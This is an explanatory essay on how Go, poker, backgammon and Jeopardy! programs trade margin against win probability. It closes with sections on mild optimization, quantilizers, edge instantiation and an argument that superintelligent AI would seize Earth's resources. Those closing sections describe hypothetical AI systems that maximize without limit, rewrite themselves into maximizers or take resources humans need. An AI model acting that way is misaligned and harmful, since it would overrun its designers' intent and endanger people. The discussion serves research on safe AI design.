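These calculations assume accurate estimates, and KataGo's play is less precise than they suggest. In Husna and Müller's endgame puzzles, it often failed to choose the most valuable move. Its sample settings file, *gtp_example.cfg*, also shortens the search to 40 percent of normal once the program is confident enough that it is winning, so that people don't have to wait for moves in decided games. A shorter search is more likely to miss a point or two.

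The same file lists slightly different default weights from those in the original paper. A win or loss still has a weight of 1.0. The weight for points still totals 0.4, but it is now split into a static part of 0.10 and a dynamic part of 0.30. The centre of the dynamic part is now shifted from the expected margin 20 percent of the way towards zero, up to a limit, and a scale of 0.75 makes the curve steeper around that centre.

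If KataGo's expected winning margin is 20 points, for example, the centre of the curve moves to about 16. The expected result then lies on the upper, flattening side of the curve, where losing a few points lowers the value slightly more than gaining the same number raises it. This shifts KataGo's choices slightly towards safe points when it is ahead and towards gambles when it is behind.

KataGo shows that a program can value points and still be extremely strong. It won between 60 and 64 percent of its games in three matches of 400 games against ELF, a strong program that trained on wins alone. But these results don't show that the reward for points made KataGo stronger, because it also had many other improvements. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* reports shorter training runs that each left out one of these improvements, but none that left out the reward for points.

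### Points as a source of feedback

One of those shorter runs does show that margins help a program learn. KataGo's network predicts the final score and who will own each crossing, as well as the winner. A version trained without the two extra predictions was rated 190 Elo points lower after about two days of training. By the Elo formula, the complete version would win about three games in four against it. The reduced version also needed roughly 1.65 times as much training to reach the same level.

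If a network misjudges one corner and the program loses, the loss alone does not show which corner it misjudged, but a record of who owned each point at the end does. A program could get this benefit by predicting margins, without trying to win by more. Wu and colleagues found a similar benefit when they trained a network on 41 values of komi and then played at only one.

KataGo also gets some feedback from pursuing points. Its self-play games continue to the end even when one side should resign, and according to *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, playing for score can still provide a good signal after the winner is clear.

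KataGo's designer chose the exchange rate in its formula, and a different game would need a different one. *Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric* (Schmidt, Moran and colleagues, 2019) proposes a way to avoid that choice, using only a ranking of outcomes from best to worst. After each self-play game, the program's reward is the share of recent games that ended worse for its side. A win that ranks above 80 percent of recent results gets a reward of 0.8, whatever its margin.

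They tested the method on a small game in which two chess kings try to pass each other on a board 3 squares wide and 9 long. A player wins by reaching the far end or capturing the other king, and faster wins and slower losses count as better outcomes. The game has no points, so the test concerns wasted moves, like the shuffling in won chess endings.

Programs that learned only from wins, losses and draws had trouble playing perfectly. They took a long time to unlearn moves that delayed a win until the move limit made the game a draw, and even at the end of training they did not resist as long as possible in lost positions. Programs with a hand-made bonus for speed soon played perfectly, but the researchers had scored them by the same bonus. The ranking method learned slowly at first because its first games were random and gave it little to compare, but it then learned quickly without a bonus.

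Schmidt and colleagues suggested Go as a natural next step, but their method might make a Go program greedy. If a program wins half its games by a wide range of margins, its narrowest wins earn just over 0.5 and its narrowest losses just under. A half-point win is then worth barely more than a half-point loss, much as it was for Leela Zero Score. The researchers' own variant would reduce this problem by adding a bonus for winning. With the bonus they tested, narrow wins would earn about 0.63 and narrow losses about 0.37. But someone has to choose the size of the bonus, which brings back the exchange rate between winning and margin that the method was meant to avoid.

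More recent work on another game, Generals.io, suggests that extra feedback matters most early in training. In this online strategy game, players expand their territory and try to capture the enemy's general. An earlier program, the best of its time, received rewards for progress during the game as well as for winning, a technique called reward shaping. It won 71.9 percent of its games against a version without the extra rewards. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a program that became better than any human by learning from wins and losses alone, in games of about 730 turns.

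The same researchers compared the two kinds of reward, with four training runs of each. After 24 hours, the runs with shaped rewards were 150 Elo points stronger on average. After 48 hours the lead had fallen to 90, and the best run without shaping had overtaken two of the four with it. The final program trained on about ten times as much play as these runs, and the researchers expect the difference to shrink further at that scale. The shaped rewards were for progress towards a win, not for a larger win, so the result doesn't show how much playing for margin would weaken a program in Generals.io. It suggests that with enough training, a program can learn to win even a very long game without any measure of how far ahead it is.

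## Do poker, backgammon and quiz programs play safe when ahead?

The three best-known poker programs, DeepStack, Libratus and Pluribus, play each hand for the highest average winnings in chips, whoever is ahead in the match. Unlike AlphaGo in Go, they do not protect a lead. A program has a reason to play safe only when a chip or point won is worth less to it than one lost, which can happen in poker tournaments, backgammon matches and quiz shows.

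### Why the score makes no difference to DeepStack, Libratus and Pluribus

All three programs play no-limit Texas hold'em. Each player holds two hidden cards and bets while up to five shared cards appear on the table. A player who folds gives up the hand and any chips already bet. The pot goes to the last player left or, if several remain, to the one with the best hand. Each hand opens with two forced bets, the larger of which is called the big blind. Poker results are easiest to compare in big blinds won per thousand hands.

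DeepStack and Libratus play against a single opponent. Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues tested DeepStack against 33 professionals (*DeepStack*, 2017), and Brown and Sandholm tested Libratus against four specialists in the two-player game (*Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*). Pluribus plays at a table of six, and Brown and Sandholm tested it against five professionals at a time (*Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*).

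| Program | Chips at the start of every hand | Hands played | Big blinds won per 1,000 hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepStack | 200 big blinds | 44,852 | 492 |
| Libratus | 200 big blinds | 120,000 | 147 |
| Pluribus | 100 big blinds | 10,000 | 48 |

The researchers reset the stacks after every hand to make each hand a separate sample of the same game. A player who had just lost everything began the next hand with as many chips as the winner, so earlier results did not affect the position a program had to play.

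The programs do not receive the score in any other way either. Libratus and Pluribus learned by playing simulated hands against themselves. After each hand, the learning method works out how many more or fewer chips the other available actions would have won, and raises the probability of the actions that would have done better. DeepStack uses the same kind of calculation during play, with a neural network to estimate the value of positions it has no time to work through. The network takes in the size of the pot relative to the stacks, the shared cards and the probabilities of each player's possible hands, and outputs values in chips, as fractions of the pot.

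A program that maximizes its average total over a match has no use for the score anyway. If it has won A chips so far and will win R in the remaining hands, its expected total is

A + E[R].

A program that maximizes its expected final total should maximize the expected result of the remaining play, whether it is far ahead or far behind, because its current lead or deficit is already fixed. If it instead maximized the chance of finishing above zero, its best play would depend heavily on that lead or deficit.

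Suppose a program leads by 150 big blinds with one hand left, and its opponent goes all in for 200. If the program folds, it loses the one big blind it has already put in. If it calls, it has a 55 percent chance of winning 200 big blinds and a 45 percent chance of losing 200, for an average gain of 20. DeepStack, Libratus and Pluribus would all call. A program that maximized only its chance of winning the match would fold, because folding guarantees a win by 149 big blinds.

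Libratus had a much larger opportunity to play safe. It finished about 17,640 big blinds ahead, and folding every hand in the two-player game loses an average of only 0.75 big blinds per hand. If it built its lead at an even pace, it could have folded every hand after about the 100,300th and still won the match. Under AlphaGo's objective, that narrower win would have been as good as the actual result.

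Each night during the match, Libratus worked out better replies to bet sizes that its opponents had used often that day. These changes depended on how the humans bet, not on who was winning. Pluribus plays a fixed strategy that ignores its opponents' habits. All three programs are therefore risk-neutral in chips and don't play more cautiously when ahead.

### Strategies that are hard to exploit

Some of the confusion may come from the word "safe", which poker researchers use for something other than protecting a lead. DeepStack and Libratus are designed to play a strategy that is hard to exploit, so even an opponent who knew it perfectly could win little from it. In rock-paper-scissors, one such strategy is to choose each option at random a third of the time. No opponent can beat it on average, but it can still lose a single game.

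A strategy can involve very little risk and still be easy to exploit. A player who always folds loses half a big blind or a whole one every hand, so the results hardly vary, but the losses add up to 750 big blinds per thousand hands. Moravčík and colleagues compared this figure with the results of a method that searches for ways to beat a program. It found ways to win at least 3,300 big blinds per thousand hands from each of three programs built for a yearly computer poker competition. It found no way to beat DeepStack, although a more thorough method might.

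Late in a hand, Libratus uses safe subgame solving to work out a more detailed strategy for the rest of that hand. "Safe" means that the new strategy should leave the opponent no better off than the old one would, whatever cards the opponent holds. Brown and Sandholm tested the technique on small versions of poker that they could analyse exactly. In one, it cut the most an opponent could win from 41 big blinds per thousand hands to 10, while an unsafe version raised it to 397. In another, both versions helped and the unsafe one did better. The guarantee covers the worst an opponent can do, and it doesn't depend on whether the program is far ahead or far behind.

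Poker programs can also be cautious for reasons unrelated to the score. Brown and Sandholm (2019) write in *Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* that an earlier version of their search made a program play too defensively. The search let the opponent choose among several ways of playing the rest of the hand but limited the program to one. For Pluribus, they gave both sides the choice.

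### Taking the luck out of the results

AIVAT, a statistical method researchers used to evaluate DeepStack and Pluribus, also reduces variance, but only in the measured results. A player's winnings over a few thousand hands depend heavily on luck, and testing a program against professionals is slow and expensive. *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (2026) gives the example of Libratus, whose match took 20 days and had a prize pool of $200,000.

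AIVAT estimates how much of a result was luck and removes it. Suppose that before the last card, a program has a 60 percent chance of winning 100 chips and a 40 percent chance of losing 100. Its position is worth 20 chips. If a bad card comes and the program loses, AIVAT takes the actual result, subtracts the estimated value after the card and adds the estimated average before it:

−100 − (−100) + 20 = 20.

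After a good card, the same calculation gives 100 − 100 + 20 = 20. The program gets the same score either way.

The estimates do not have to be accurate. If they were +80 and −80 instead of +100 and −100, the estimated average would be 16, and the scores would be 36 after a good card and −4 after a bad one. The average score would still be 0.6 × 36 − 0.4 × 4 = 20 chips. Poor estimates therefore leave more noise but favour neither side. AIVAT also corrects for the program's own random choices, because the researchers know the probability of each. It can't correct for human players' choices in this way, because nobody knows their probabilities.

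According to *AIVAT* (2016), the method cuts the standard deviation of results to about a third, so researchers need only about a tenth as many hands. For DeepStack, it cut the standard deviation by 85 percent, which reduces the number of hands needed by a factor of about 44. Researchers apply the method to the record of play, so it does not affect how the program plays.

The scoring affected the human players' incentives. Brown and Sandholm could not usefully apply AIVAT to individual humans, but they paid the professionals who played Pluribus between $0.40 and $1.60 per hand, based on results adjusted to reduce the effect of luck. The players also didn't know each other's scores, so the researchers concluded that they had no incentive to take or avoid risks to finish ahead of one another. In the DeepStack study, only the top three finishers won prizes, so a player who expected to come fourth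 might have had a reason to gamble.

### Tournaments, where prizes depend on placing

In a poker tournament, players pay an entry fee and receive chips that they cannot cash in. Players are out when they lose all their chips, and the last ones remaining win the prizes. In a common format, the top three receive 50, 30 and 20 percent of the prize money. Doubling a player's chips does not double the prize they can expect, so playing to win chips is not the same as playing to win money.

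Poker players estimate what a stack is worth with a formula called the Independent Chip Model. It assumes that each player's chance of finishing first equals their share of the chips. To find the chance of finishing second, it supposes in turn that each other player has won and divides second place in proportion to the remaining chips. If player i has sᵢ of the S chips in play, and the prizes are P₁, P₂ and P₃, the stack is worth

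P₁ × sᵢ/S + P₂ × Σⱼ (sⱼ/S) × sᵢ/(S − sⱼ) + P₃ × (chance of finishing third),

where the sum covers the other players.

Take three players with equal stacks and prizes of 50, 30 and 20. Each stack is worth a third of the total, or 33.3. If one player bets everything against another and wins, the winner holds two thirds of the chips, which are worth

2/3 × 50 + 1/3 × 30 = 43.3.

The loser finishes third and receives 20. A player who is deciding whether to take this bet stands to gain 10 and to lose 13.3, so the chance of winning, p, has to satisfy

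43.3p + 20(1 − p) ≥ 33.3,

which gives p ≥ 57.1 percent. In a game for cash, 50 percent would be enough. The difference goes to the third player, whose stack rises in value from 33.3 to 36.7 without a card being played.

This caution differs from a leader's caution in Go, where a player who is behind should welcome risk. Here every player has reason to be cautious, and the leader has less reason than the others. Suppose one player holds half the chips and the other two hold a quarter each. By the same formula, the leader needs a 52.9 percent chance of winning to justify an all-in bet against one of them. That opponent needs 59.1 percent, because a loss could put them out of the tournament but would still leave the leader with a quarter of the chips.

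*Computing an Approximate Jam/Fold Equilibrium for 3-player No-Limit Texas Hold'em Tournaments* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2008) gives a more extreme example. Three players have 5,000, 4,900 and 100 chips. The player with 100 folds and the player with 5,000 goes all-in. If the player with 4,900 folds, the player with 100 will probably be eliminated soon, and the other two are then about equally likely to finish first or second, for an average of $40 each from a $100 prize pool. If the player with 4,900 calls with an even chance of winning, they finish first or third, for an average of $35. They would need to win about two times in three for calling to be worthwhile.

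Ganzfried and Sandholm then computed how three players should play near the end of a tournament, with 13,500 chips in play and a big blind of 600. They restricted the players to going all-in or folding before any shared cards appeared, a common way to play when the blinds are large. Starting from the chip-value formula, their program found strategies for each of 946 chip distributions, used them to update each distribution's value, and repeated the process. In later work, they showed that no player could gain more than 5 cents of a $100 prize pool by switching to another all-in-or-fold strategy.

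The table shows how often each player goes all-in when all three stacks are equal. The button acts first, then the small blind, then the big blind.

| Decision | Tournament | Single hand for cash |
|---|---|---|
| Button acts first | 37.6% | 35.5% |
| Small blind, after the button folds | 65.2% | 63.3% |
| Small blind, after the button goes all-in | 8.8% | 23.4% |
| Big blind, after only the button goes all-in | 14.5% | 30.8% |
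| Big blind, after only the small blind goes all-in | 27.3% | 46.6% |
| Big blind, after both go all-in | 2.1% | 19.7% |

Players call all-in bets much less often in the tournament, but the first player to bet goes all-in slightly more often. Caution explains both results. Each player knows that the others are reluctant to call, so a first bet is more likely to win the blinds without being called.

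The last row shows the largest difference. A big blind who folds after two all-in bets keeps 3,900 chips and will almost certainly face a single opponent, a position worth about 35.8. Calling is worth 50 after a win and an average of 25 after a loss, if the two losers share the second and third prizes. The big blind therefore needs a 43 percent chance of beating both opponents to call, compared with 29 percent in a game for cash. Since the stacks are equal, the higher requirement does not come from protecting a lead.

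The chip-value formula is an approximation that differed from the computed values by an average of 37 cents out of a $100 prize pool, and by $2.99 at most. It overvalued a player's stack when most of it was about to go into the pot as a forced bet.

### Why the caution nearly disappears with two players

When only two players are left, both are certain of at least second prize and are playing for the difference between second and first. A player's chance of winning is then close to their share of the chips. *A Near-Optimal Strategy for a Heads-Up No-Limit Texas Hold'em Poker Tournament* (Miltersen and Sørensen, 2007) confirmed this for a tournament with 8,000 chips in play and a big blind of 600. The paper's strategy also only goes all-in or folds, and its chance of winning is within 1.4 percentage points of the best possible.

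A leader in a two-player poker tournament has no reason to avoid a fair bet, because play continues until one player has every chip and a small lead is never enough to win. A player with 6,000 of the 8,000 chips wins about 75 percent of the time. After a fair coin flip for 2,000 chips, the player has either won the tournament or has half the chips and a 50 percent chance of winning, so the average is still 75 percent. In the normal model of a Go game, a fair flip lowers the leader's chance of winning, because the game will soon end and a lead of any size wins.

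Miltersen and Sørensen also tested a strategy that plays every hand of the tournament as a separate cash game. Against the best possible counter-strategy, its chance of winning the tournament was less than 0.1 percentage points lower than that of the strategy they had computed for the tournament. At many stack sizes, including equal ones, the tournament strategy was slightly more willing to take risks than the cash-game strategy. The order of the forced bets gives one player a small advantage in each hand, so a player who expects a bad position in the next hand has some reason to try to end the tournament in the current one.

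DeepStack and Libratus would lose little by treating each hand of a two-player tournament separately, as long as they adjusted to the changing stacks. But with three players left, a program that considered only chips would call all-in bets far too often.

### Doubling in backgammon

Backgammon players become cautious or bold depending on the score, and the effect is easy to calculate. Two players roll dice to race their pieces around a board. Before a roll, a player may offer to double the number of points the game is worth. The opponent must accept or concede the game at its current value.

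When they play for money, every point has the same value. An opponent who concedes a one-point game loses 1 point. One who accepts and has a chance p of winning will average

2p − 2(1 − p) = 4p − 2.

That is better than −1 whenever p is above 25 percent. This calculation leaves out later doubles and the rarer wins that count double or triple, but it is the usual starting point.

The first player to reach a set number of points wins a backgammon match, so the same double can be right at one score and wrong at another. Suppose the leader needs one more point and the other player needs two. The players are equally strong, and the next roll will decide the current game.

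| Player about to roll | Chance of winning the game | Average points, without and with a double | Chance of winning the match, without and with a double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 70% | +0.4 and +0.8 | 85% and 70% |
| Trailing player | 40% | −0.2 and −0.4 | 20% and 40% |

In a money game, the leader should double and the trailing player should not, but in the match both decisions reverse. The leader needs only one point, so winning two is no better than winning one, but losing two would lose the match instead of leaving the scores level. The trailing player would lose the match by losing even one point, so doubling adds no risk and means that winning the game also wins the match.

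Backgammon programs that play matches, such as GNU Backgammon, use a table of the chances of winning the match from every score, and they make the doubling decision with the highest average chance. Like AlphaGo, they turn down a bet that gains points on average if it lowers their chance of winning the match. Many tournaments forbid doubling for one game after a player first comes within a point of victory. Without this rule, the trailing player would double at the first opportunity.

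### Watson's bets on Jeopardy!

Watson, a question-answering system built by IBM, beat two of the best human players of the American quiz show Jeopardy! in a televised match in February 2011. Three players compete to answer clues. A correct answer adds the clue's dollar value to a player's score, and a wrong one subtracts it. Three of the clues are Daily Doubles, which only the player who picks them may answer. Before seeing the clue, that player bets any amount from $5 up to their whole score, or up to a fixed limit if that is higher. The game ends with Final Jeopardy, a single clue on which all players bet secretly.

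*Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!* (Tesauro, Gondek and colleagues, 2014) describes how the team chose Watson's bets. Gerald Tesauro had earlier written a backgammon program that learned by playing against itself, and the team used a similar method for Watson. They built a simulator of human contestants from records of thousands of past episodes. They then trained a neural network on millions of simulated games to estimate Watson's chance of winning, given the three scores and the clues remaining.

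If Watson has a score of S and a probability p of answering correctly, the value of a bet b is

E(b) = p × V(S + b) + (1 − p) × V(S − b),

where V is the network's estimated chance of winning afterwards. Watson estimated p partly from how well it had done on earlier clues in the same category. The basic method was to calculate E(b) for every allowed bet and choose the highest. Watson was therefore risk-neutral about winning, but not about dollars.

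The resulting bets were often large, even when Watson led. In one practice game, Watson had $11,000 early in the second round and its two opponents had $4,200 each. It had answered all four earlier clues in the category correctly, and the team estimated that it had a 75 percent chance of answering the next one correctly. A bet of about $9,300 gave Watson the best chance of winning the game. The best bet would have been the $5 minimum if its chance of answering correctly had been 45 percent, and the whole $11,000 if it had been 85 percent.

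A large lead early in the round was not a reason for caution, because many clues remained and more money could guarantee a win. A player who enters Final Jeopardy with more than twice the second player's score is certain to win with a small bet. Contestants call this position a lockout, and a bet at good odds brings a leader closer to it.

Late in a game, the best bet can depend on the exact scores. In another practice game, Watson had $19,800 and its rivals had $14,300 and $13,000, with four clues worth a total of $2,400 left before Final Jeopardy. A bet of about $3,000 was one good choice, since Watson would stay ahead even after a wrong answer. Its chance of winning also rose steeply for bets above $6,400. If Watson bet $6,400 and answered this clue and the remaining four correctly, it would reach $28,600, exactly twice its nearest rival's score.

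Tesauro and colleagues also compared human bets on the last Daily Double of a game with those their method recommended.

| Player's position | Average human bet | Recommended bet | Estimated loss in chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading | $2,590 | $5,380 | 0.9 to 2.2 percentage points |
| Trailing | $3,120 | $6,970 | 4.8 to 5.5 percentage points |

The method recommends smaller bets for leaders than for trailing players, as we would expect when only winning counts. But the human leaders were about twice as cautious as they should have been. Watson's earlier betting rules, which tried to safely extend a lead or catch up, won 61 percent of simulated games. The network's bets won 64 percent even when it ignored how well Watson was doing in the category, and 67 percent when it included this.

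### The added limits on risk

The team modified the formula because its bets frightened them and they knew that the network, the simulator and the estimates of Watson's accuracy could all be wrong. They added a penalty that grew with the difference between Watson's chance of winning after a right answer and after a wrong one. They also capped how much a wrong answer could reduce Watson's chance of winning, compared with making the minimum bet.

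In the practice game where Watson led by $11,000 to $4,200, the limits cut its bet from $9,300 to $6,700. Tesauro and colleagues call this "an inexpensive form of disaster insurance". In extensive simulations, the smaller bet lowered Watson's chance of winning from 76.6 to 76.4 percent but raised its chance of winning after a wrong answer by more than 10 percentage points.

Across all Daily Doubles, the limits reduced the average risk of a bet from 16.4 to 11.3 percent. They also lowered Watson's chance of winning a game by 0.3 percentage points. Since Watson found between 1.5 and 2 Daily Doubles per game, the reduction was about 0.15 to 0.2 points per bet.

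AlphaGo gives up points to raise its estimated chance of winning, but Watson limited its bets even when that lowered its estimated chance. If the estimates had been perfect, the limits could only have done harm, because a game ends in a win or a loss and reaching the same result more steadily has no value. The limits can help when the estimates are wrong, as can keeping spare points in Go. In some endgames the cap did improve Watson's chances, because its network underestimated the chance of a lockout and would otherwise have led it to bet too much. The team later replaced the network with direct simulations near the end of games, which removed most of these errors.

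Appearances also influenced one of the team's decisions about Final Jeopardy. If the leader has $15,000 and the second player has $10,500, the leader normally bets $6,001, which guarantees a win after a correct answer. The second player can then bet no more than $1,500 and win whenever the leader is wrong. A leader who expects this small bet can bet less than $3,000 and win in every case. But if the second player instead bets everything and answers correctly, the leader loses a game that the normal bet could have won.

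Watson's calculations sometimes favoured the small bet, but the team overruled them in the first series of practice games. They doubted that their model of human betting was accurate enough, and they thought losing this way would be embarrassing. The situation came up in five games of that series, and the second player never made the small bet that Watson's small bet would have countered.

For the televised match, the team changed the objective itself. They debated how much credit Watson should get for finishing second, ahead of one of the show's two greatest champions, and settled on half. Watson then chose its Daily Double bets to maximize

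P(first) + 0.5 × P(second) = 0.5 + 0.5 × (P(first) − P(third)).

Watson would make a large bet only if the bet raised its chance of finishing first by more than its chance of finishing third. It would therefore reject a bet that raised the chance of first place from 60 to 64 percent and of third place from 10 to 16 percent, although a program that maximized only its chance of winning would make it. The team also kept the other limits on risk. They estimated that Watson's bets lowered the score combining its chances of first and third place by an average of 0.3 percentage points in the first game of the match and 0.55 in the second, mostly because of the limits they had imposed.

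## Is a program that settles for a narrow win optimizing mildly?

Even when AlphaGo wins by only half a point, it picks moves throughout the game to raise its chance of winning. It is moderate only about points, unlike a person who is content with a half-point win and has usually stopped trying for anything better.

Researchers who study the risks of powerful AI care about this difference because they want to build systems that do a task well enough and then stop. Several have used game programs as examples.

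### Ways to pursue a goal

Full optimization means choosing the action that scores highest on the objective, however small the gain. If a full optimizer of win probability estimates that three moves win 97, 98 and 98.01 percent of the time, it plays the third, even if that move gives up 20 points of margin. AlphaGo only approximates this, because it has time to examine only a tiny fraction of the possible continuations. But it has no rule for when a move is good enough, and more time would generally bring it closer to the best one.

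A satisficer accepts any option whose value reaches a set level. The economist Herbert Simon introduced the idea in the 1950s to describe how people make decisions. If the level is 95 percent, all three moves are acceptable, and the rule doesn't determine which one the program plays.

Mild optimization, a looser idea, means pursuing a goal well enough and then stopping, without searching for the most extreme way to achieve it. Arbital's *Mild optimization*, a page on a website about mathematics and AI alignment, gives the example of an AI told to paint one car pink. A mild optimizer paints the car and stops, and "isn't driven to max out the twentieth decimal place" of its score. This differs from having little impact on the world, because an AI that tries as hard as it can to avoid side effects is still optimizing fully and may find strange ways to avoid them.

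That description covers how a system should behave but not how to build it. The best-known proposed method is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor introduced in a 2016 workshop paper while she was at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, a quantilizer starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, called γ, such as how often people take each action in the same situation. It sorts the actions by expected value, keeps the top share q, and picks one of these at random, with common actions more likely than rare ones.

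Keeping only the top tenth of the distribution makes any action at most ten times as likely as it was before. In general, if Q(a) is the chance that the quantilizer takes action a,

Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q.

Suppose each action also has a cost c(a), which is never negative and which the designers forgot to include in the objective. Multiplying both sides by the cost and adding up all actions gives

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ γ(a)c(a).

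A 0.1-quantilizer's expected cost is therefore at most 10 times that of ordinary behaviour, and a 0.01-quantilizer's is at most 100 times. Taylor also showed that no strategy with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected value. *When to use quantilization* gives a reason to expect the cost of ordinary behaviour to be low. People who design an objective may forget some possible failures, but they are unlikely to leave out the mistakes they often make themselves.

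AlphaGo has most of the parts of a quantilizer but combines them differently. Its first policy network imitated human experts, so that network's probabilities could serve as the base distribution γ. If the network gave a move a 1 in 10,000 chance, as it probably did for Lee Sedol's wedge in game 4, a 0.1-quantilizer would play the move at most once in 1,000 tries. AlphaGo would play it every time if its search rated it best.

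A quantilizer's guarantee also weakens over a long game. A program that quantilizes each move separately can make a particular sequence of two moves up to 100 times as likely as in human play, and a sequence of three up to 1,000 times. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers do poorly in repeated games and that much depends on the choice of γ. How to train a quantilizer is also an open problem, according to a reply on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation.

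### Why a goal with a maximum still rewards more effort

AlphaGo's objective has a highest possible value, a certain win. A program with such a goal still has no reason to relax when it is nearly there, because any remaining uncertainty about the result can always be reduced a little further. Arbital gives the example of an AI that gets 1 for painting at least one car and 0 otherwise. This AI still ranks a plan with a 0.9999 chance of success above one with a 0.999 chance.

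Soares (2017), in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, makes the same argument with a scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water. The broom gets no extra credit for extra buckets, but if it is 99.9 percent sure that the cauldron is full and has resources to spare, it will use them to become surer. It might keep bringing water in case the cauldron leaks, or in case "full" means slightly above the brim. Soares, then MIRI's executive director, traces the problem to the instruction to maximize the expected score, which turns a modest task into an open-ended one.

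A footnote in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, describes a similar case, in which an agent's only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, the agent can use extra resources to check that it really has 32 and that they meet the specifications, and then check again. Each check is worth much less than the one before, but the agent keeps checking as long as no other action has a higher expected value.

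The gains shrink quickly. Suppose a task has a 1 percent chance of failure, and each unit of some resource divides that chance by ten.

| Units used | Chance of failure | Gain from the last unit | Gain after a cost of 0.1 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | | |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.9 percentage points | +0.8 |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.09 percentage points | −0.01 |
| 3 | 0.001% | 0.009 percentage points | −0.091 |

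If there is no penalty for using units, a maximizer uses all of them, because the gain never reaches zero. If each unit carries a penalty equivalent to 0.1 percentage points, it stops after one. The agent is still a full optimizer, but it now maximizes success minus the penalty. It stops in a sensible place only if its designers have set reasonable penalties for everything it could use up.

A satisficer that needs a 99.5 percent chance of success must use at least one unit, but using a thousand would also satisfy its rule. Arbital adds that an AI that can change its own program could satisfy the rule by turning itself into a maximizer, so a satisficer may not stay mild.

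How a quantilizer behaves depends on what people usually do. Suppose people use no units half of the time, one unit 40 percent of the time, two units 9 percent, three units 0.9 percent and more than three 0.1 percent. A 0.1-quantilizer picks from the most successful tenth of this behaviour, so it uses two units 90 percent of the time, three 9 percent and more than three 1 percent. It is usually moderate, but it goes beyond three units ten times as often as people do, which is the most that Taylor's bound allows.

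A deadline can prevent some of this effort. *Paperclips, broad and narrow scope goals, and the over-verification problem* argues that an AI with the goal of delivering milk within ten minutes has no reason to keep checking after that. If the goal is to deliver milk as soon as possible, the AI might deliver it and then use huge resources to confirm that it had. A Go game has a natural deadline, because nothing a program does after the count can change the result. But a deadline does not limit what an AI does beforehand, so the AI with ten minutes to deliver milk can still gain a little certainty from anything it can use in that time.

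A limited goal makes extreme plans less attractive when they are likely to fail. Suppose an AI can either make 1,000 paperclips for certain or try a drastic plan that has a 1 percent chance of making a billion and otherwise makes none. An AI that maximizes the number of paperclips tries the drastic plan, because it produces 10 million on average. An AI that needs only 1,000 rejects the plan because it would almost certainly fail. Go programs that chose moves by average score overreached for the same reason as the first AI, while programs that count wins avoid such gambles when they are ahead. The limited AI would still choose a drastic plan if it were even slightly more likely to succeed than the ordinary one.

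### Yudkowsky's reading of AlphaGo

MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky applied this way of thinking to AlphaGo during the Lee Sedol match. In *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo’s Wins* (2016), he wrote that the program disregards the size of its win and aims only to be "utterly certain of winning by at least 0.5 points". On this reading, a half-point win is an extreme result, even though the margin looks modest.

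He presented the match as an example of "edge instantiation", his term for the tendency of highly optimized solutions to lie at the edge of what is possible and to lack features that people expect. Human players who try to win usually build up a visible lead, so commentators expected a strong program to do the same. AlphaGo's objective did not require a visible lead, and its best moves often did not produce one.

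Soares quotes a more general version from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. When an objective depends on only some of the variables a system controls, optimizing it often pushes the others to extreme values. The margin in Go is a variable of this kind, and half a point is its lowest winning value.

This explanation fits cautious moves better than indifferent ones, because once every sensible move wins, the objective favors neither a larger nor a smaller margin. The program can then give away points carelessly and still win, as long as it keeps a lead of half a point.

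Yudkowsky also argued that people should distrust their own criticism of AlphaGo's moves, because when an expert prefers a different move, the expert has probably misjudged one of the two. He compared spotting AlphaGo's mistakes to predicting stock prices by eye. After AlphaGo lost game 4, he added a note saying that the loss had at least partly invalidated the post and that the program seemed to be "superhuman with bugs". He also allowed that near-even games might be a quirk of the Monte Carlo method and not a sign of extremely efficient play.

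Other programs support that second thought. Crazy Stone won narrowly without superhuman skill, and SAI's small margins against weak opponents seem to have done little to make its wins safer. Yudkowsky was right about the objective, but a narrow margin is poor evidence of how well a program optimizes it.

He also didn't take the close scores as a sign of deception. As far as he knew, AlphaGo's design didn't include a model of human players, so it probably had no way to hide its lead from Lee, and the apparent modesty of its play was a side effect of how Go is scored.

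### What an indifferent winner leaves over

AlphaGo is still moderate in one sense. A program that maximizes its margin plays for every point, while AlphaGo often gives up points it does not need to win. Because AlphaGo is indifferent to those extra points, someone could add a weak second goal to determine what happens to them.

In the sigmoid model of the win curve, with a steepness of 0.5, even a weak second goal could make a program give away points. A program that leads by 20 points loses only 0.003 percentage points of win probability by giving up one. Suppose it also gets a reward worth 0.01 percentage points for each point it gives up. It will give up 3 points, because giving up a fourth would lower its win probability by more than the reward is worth. If the reward is ten times as large, it will give up 8 and still have about a 99.8 percent chance of winning.

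The second goal has this influence only because the points barely affect the main goal. In a close game, giving up one point would lower the chance of winning by 12 percentage points, and a small reward for giving up or keeping points would make no difference. A programmer could just as easily reward the program for keeping points, as KataGo's designer did, so indifference to the margin does not by itself make a program give points away.

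The same question came up about a far more powerful kind of AI on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk. Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024) responds to people who expect advanced AI to leave Earth alone because the solar system has plenty of other resources. Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. Yudkowsky compares asking an AI for this share to asking Bernard Arnault, a businessman with a fortune of $170 billion, for $77. Arnault has no reason to hand over the money just because he would hardly notice the loss.

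Some commenters drew the opposite conclusion from games. A person who plays Stockfish will lose but may still capture three pawns, because Stockfish is not built specifically to prevent that. Another commenter observed that the points AlphaGo gives away late in a won game do not even make its win safer. A stronger player can thus let a weaker one achieve a separate goal, as long as that goal does not interfere with winning.

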